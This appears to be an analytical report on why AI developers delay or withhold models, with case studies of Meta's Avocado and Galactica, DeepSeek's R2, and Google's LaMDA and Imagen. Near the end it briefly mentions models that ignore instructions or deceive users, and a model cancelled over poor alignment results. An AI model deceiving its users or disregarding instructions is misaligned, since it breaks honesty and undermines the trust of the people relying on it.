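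A developer may also skip releasing a commercial model because it will soon have a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs $70 million of further training, testing and safeguards before launch, and would then earn $30 million a month after serving costs. If it will be ready in two months and a better model in four, it would earn only $60 million before being replaced, so the developer should skip it. If the better model is delayed by two months, the older one could earn $120 million and would be worth launching.

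Some of these models are the best in the world at something, as OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model was in 2025. A developer testing a new training method may reward a model only for correct proofs, which doesn't teach it to keep answers short, follow instructions or use other software. If the model got the requested format right 90% of the time, a customer's program that relied on 20 such answers in a row would work only 12% of the time. Similarly, Parti could compose elaborate scenes but could not reliably draw more than seven objects of one kind, and when researchers asked for a plate with no bananas, it tended to draw bananas. A developer can often do better by using a new training method in its next general model than by repairing the experimental one.

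### Launching behind the competition

Customers compare a new flagship model's test scores and price with those of rival models already on sale. A model that would have led the field in autumn may be unremarkable by spring. The revenue (R) in this report's opening decision rule therefore depends on the model's rank as well as its quality, and that rank falls while the developer works on the model.

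The developer can train the model further or train a new one. Suppose the model scores 50 on a general index, the best rival scores 56, and rivals gain 2 points a month. Further training adds 4 points a month for two months, then 1 point a month as the easy improvements run out. A new model would take nine months and score 76.

| Months from now | Best rival | Current model, trained further | New model |
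|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | – |
| 3 | 62 | 59 | – |
| 9 | 74 | 65 | 76 |

The current model never catches up. It comes closest after two months, then falls further behind with each month of extra work. The developer should launch it at two months or not at all, and put its effort into the new model. But nobody inside a company has this table, so managers can't be sure that the next month of training won't bring another 4 points. This is how a delay of a few weeks turns into several months, as happened with Meta's Behemoth.

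A developer that releases a poor flagship model can lose more than that model's sales. Disappointed customers may not try the next one, and researchers would rather join a company that seems to be winning. A developer can limit the damage by lowering expectations, as OpenAI did when it called GPT-4.5 a research preview.

### Meta's Avocado

After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta planned to launch a new text model, code-named Avocado, in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed it from that month until at least May. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, three unnamed people said the model had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing. It did better than Google's year-old Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0, released in November,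 according to the extract in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. Meta was therefore between four months and a year behind Google.

Meta did not confirm any of this. Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters quote a spokesperson as saying that the next model "will be good" but that showing Meta's "rapid trajectory" mattered more. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told investors the same in January, so Meta had begun to lower expectations before the reported delay. The spokesperson did not deny the postponement or blame it on safety. Reuters also found a person who placed Avocado's performance between the same two Gemini models and expected its release in May or June, though this person may have been one of the newspaper's sources.

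The Times' sources also said that Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's own products, but had not reached a decision. Meta needs a model for its apps whether or not it sells access to one, but licensing a competitor's would have been awkward for a company planning to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year, largely in pursuit of superintelligence. If the sources are right that Meta's AI leaders considered it anyway, they probably did not think Avocado was good enough.

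Meta evidently didn't require its models to rank first before launching the Muse family on 12 October, seven months after the reported delay. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports Meta's claim that the models can compete at the frontier, and the headline of Forlini (2026), *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, repeats it as fact. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder, the second strongest of them, 44 on its general index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 the following month.

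### DeepSeek's successor to R1

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and the press soon expected an R2. Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to release R2 in May. DeepSeek never announced a date, so outsiders can measure the delay only against a plan that unnamed people described.

DeepSeek's one clear public statement about R2 came in March 2025, when its official account responded to a rumour of a launch on the 17th by telling user groups that "The release of R2 is fake news", according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025). In August, TechNode (2025) reported that DeepSeek had denied another rumoured date, but attributed the denial to a person familiar with the company's plans.

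All the explanations for the delay came from the press. *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (Sophia, 2025) cites a June report in The Information that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance. In August, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), in the Financial Times, gave a different main reason. It reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the company could not complete a training run on them even with Huawei's engineers in its office. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed further explanations from the Chinese outlet Mydrivers.

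| Reported reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Liang was dissatisfied with the model | Two unnamed people, to The Information; also reported by the Financial Times |
| Training on Huawei's chips failed | Unnamed people, one of whom called it the main reason, to the Financial Times |
| Labelling the training data took too long | One unnamed person, to the Financial Times |
| Good Chinese training data and advanced chips were scarce | Industry sources, to Mydrivers |

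Only Liang's dissatisfaction would be a reason to hold back a trained model, because a failed run on Huawei's chips would have left nothing to release. Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, so it may have lost months to the failed attempt and then produced a model that Liang didn't think was good enough. The Information's sources said engineers had spent several months refining R2 while they waited for his approval, which suggests that some version existed by June.

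DeepSeek kept releasing other models in the meantime. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* notes that the company released V3.1, which could switch into a reasoning mode, that August. V3.2 followed in December. An update with a modest name attracts less scrutiny than the successor to a famous model, so a company can release one without claiming to lead the field. V3.1's reasoning mode may also have made a separate reasoning model less necessary.

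DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, on 24 April 2026, according to *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026). That was nearly a year after R2's reported launch date. The Financial Times' sources had said Liang wanted a model that would keep DeepSeek in the lead. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, judged the model to be almost on the frontier at a fraction of the price, so Liang seems to have accepted one slightly behind the leaders.

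Waiting also hurt DeepSeek. TrendForce reported that use of the company's models fell sharply while R2 was late. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that many developers had moved to Alibaba's Qwen3, which used more efficient versions of DeepSeek's main ideas.

### Google before ChatGPT

An impressive model can still say something foolish or offensive, and that risk matters more to a company with a large business to protect. Suppose a chatbot would earn $100 million for whoever launches it, but has a 10% chance of a failure so embarrassing that the company loses 1% of its existing business. The expected loss is $30,000 for a start-up with $30 million of business, so it launches, but $150 million for a search company with $150 billion of business, so it doesn't.

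Google was in roughly this position between 2020 and 2022. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and said it was not offering a public demonstration because such models were hard to make safe and unbiased. Meena's successor, LaMDA, became famous when a Google engineer decided it was sentient. In 2022 Google released a limited version to the public through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that the internal version he had seen was "a lot more toxic", according to PPC Land.

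In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, a Google employee asked executives whether the company had missed an opportunity by holding back LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* adds that the executives said Google had similar abilities but more to lose, and Gizmodo gives much the same account. All three articles relied on one CNBC report, so they count as a single source, though a good one because it dates from the time.

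Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin have both since described Google as cautious, but they differ over whether it was right to be. Pichai said in October 2025 that the chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). Brin said the company had "messed up" by investing too little, and had been "too scared" to show its work to people "because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). Brin's account of the motive is more persuasive because it reflects less well on Google. Underinvestment also matters, because a company that doesn't take a technology seriously has little reason to release it quickly.

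Google gave written reasons for withholding its image generators. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) says that the researchers behind Imagen would not release its code or a public demonstration because they feared that people would use it for harassment and misinformation. They had also trained it partly on a collection of web images in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs, and it tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. A month later, Parti's researchers wrote that they were "unable to release our model directly to the public", which suggests that the decision may not have been theirs.

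Imagen beat OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, scoring 7.27 to DALL-E 2's 10.39 (lower is better), and human judges also preferred its pictures. But it was worse at drawing people. When judges had to choose which of two pictures looked more real, they picked Imagen's over an actual photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the pictures contained no people. The researchers listed this weakness among their reasons for holding the model back. Bad pictures of people would have harmed those who saw themselves misrepresented and embarrassed Google, so concern about harm is hard to separate from fear of embarrassment.

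### Galactica and the arrival of ChatGPT

Meta soon suffered the kind of embarrassment Google had feared. On 15 November 2022 it opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model that it said could write scientific papers and encyclopedia articles complete with references. Testers found that it produced biased text that only looked scientific, according to Silicon Republic. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that within three days the team thanked people for their feedback and paused the demonstration. The team did not give the criticism as its reason, but the timing strongly suggests it was. Meta withdrew only the demonstration; *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) points out that anyone could still use the code.

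Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, but people loved it. This may be because the public forgives newcomers more readily, but the products also differed. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, so false statements defeated its purpose, whereas many people used ChatGPT to write emails and poems.

ChatGPT got people used to chatbots that make mistakes, which made a mistake less embarrassing for Google. Pichai said he realised that "the window had shifted". ChatGPT also made waiting riskier. In the earlier example, the search company expects to be $50 million worse off if it launches. But if staying out now carries a 10% chance of losing 2% of its business to a rival, waiting has an expected cost of $300 million, so the company expects to lose less by launching.

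Fortune (2023) reported that by early 2023 Google had told its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, and that some employees complained that its chatbot, Bard, was rushed. The fear of embarrassment proved well founded when Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had appeared the day before. Mollman (2023) describes employees questioning Pichai about the company's plans after the "demoralizing" demonstration. Google kept going and now sells some of the leading models. Fear of a foolish answer is therefore mostly a past reason for withholding a whole model, though it can still delay a feature.

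### Safety as an excuse for a weak model

A company with a disappointing model could say the model needs more safety testing. The claim sounds responsible, and outsiders can't easily check it. But it invites questions about what the tests found, and a company that hints at dangerous abilities will look foolish if the model turns out to be ordinary. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek made this claim. Meta talked about its next models, and DeepSeek said almost nothing.

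A model that ignores instructions or deceives its users is both unsafe and a bad product. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor alignment results, which could have justified the decision on grounds of either safety or product quality.

Test scores from before the decision are the simplest way to check whether a developer held a model back because it was weak. Imagen's scores show that Google was not citing bias to hide an inferior model, and Anthropic published enough about Mythos Preview's hacking ability to rule out weakness as its reason. A developer that cites danger but publishes no scores and lets no outside evaluator run the model deserves more suspicion.

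If the developer spends the delay raising the model's scores in coding and reasoning, or drops the model for a new one, weak results are a likelier explanation than missing safeguards. Staff behaviour can point to weak results before anything is released, since engineers with access to an excellent unreleased model have little reason to use a competitor's for their own work. A security restriction could force them to, as OpenAI's did for some work on Astra, but the company should then be able to say which restriction it was and when it began.
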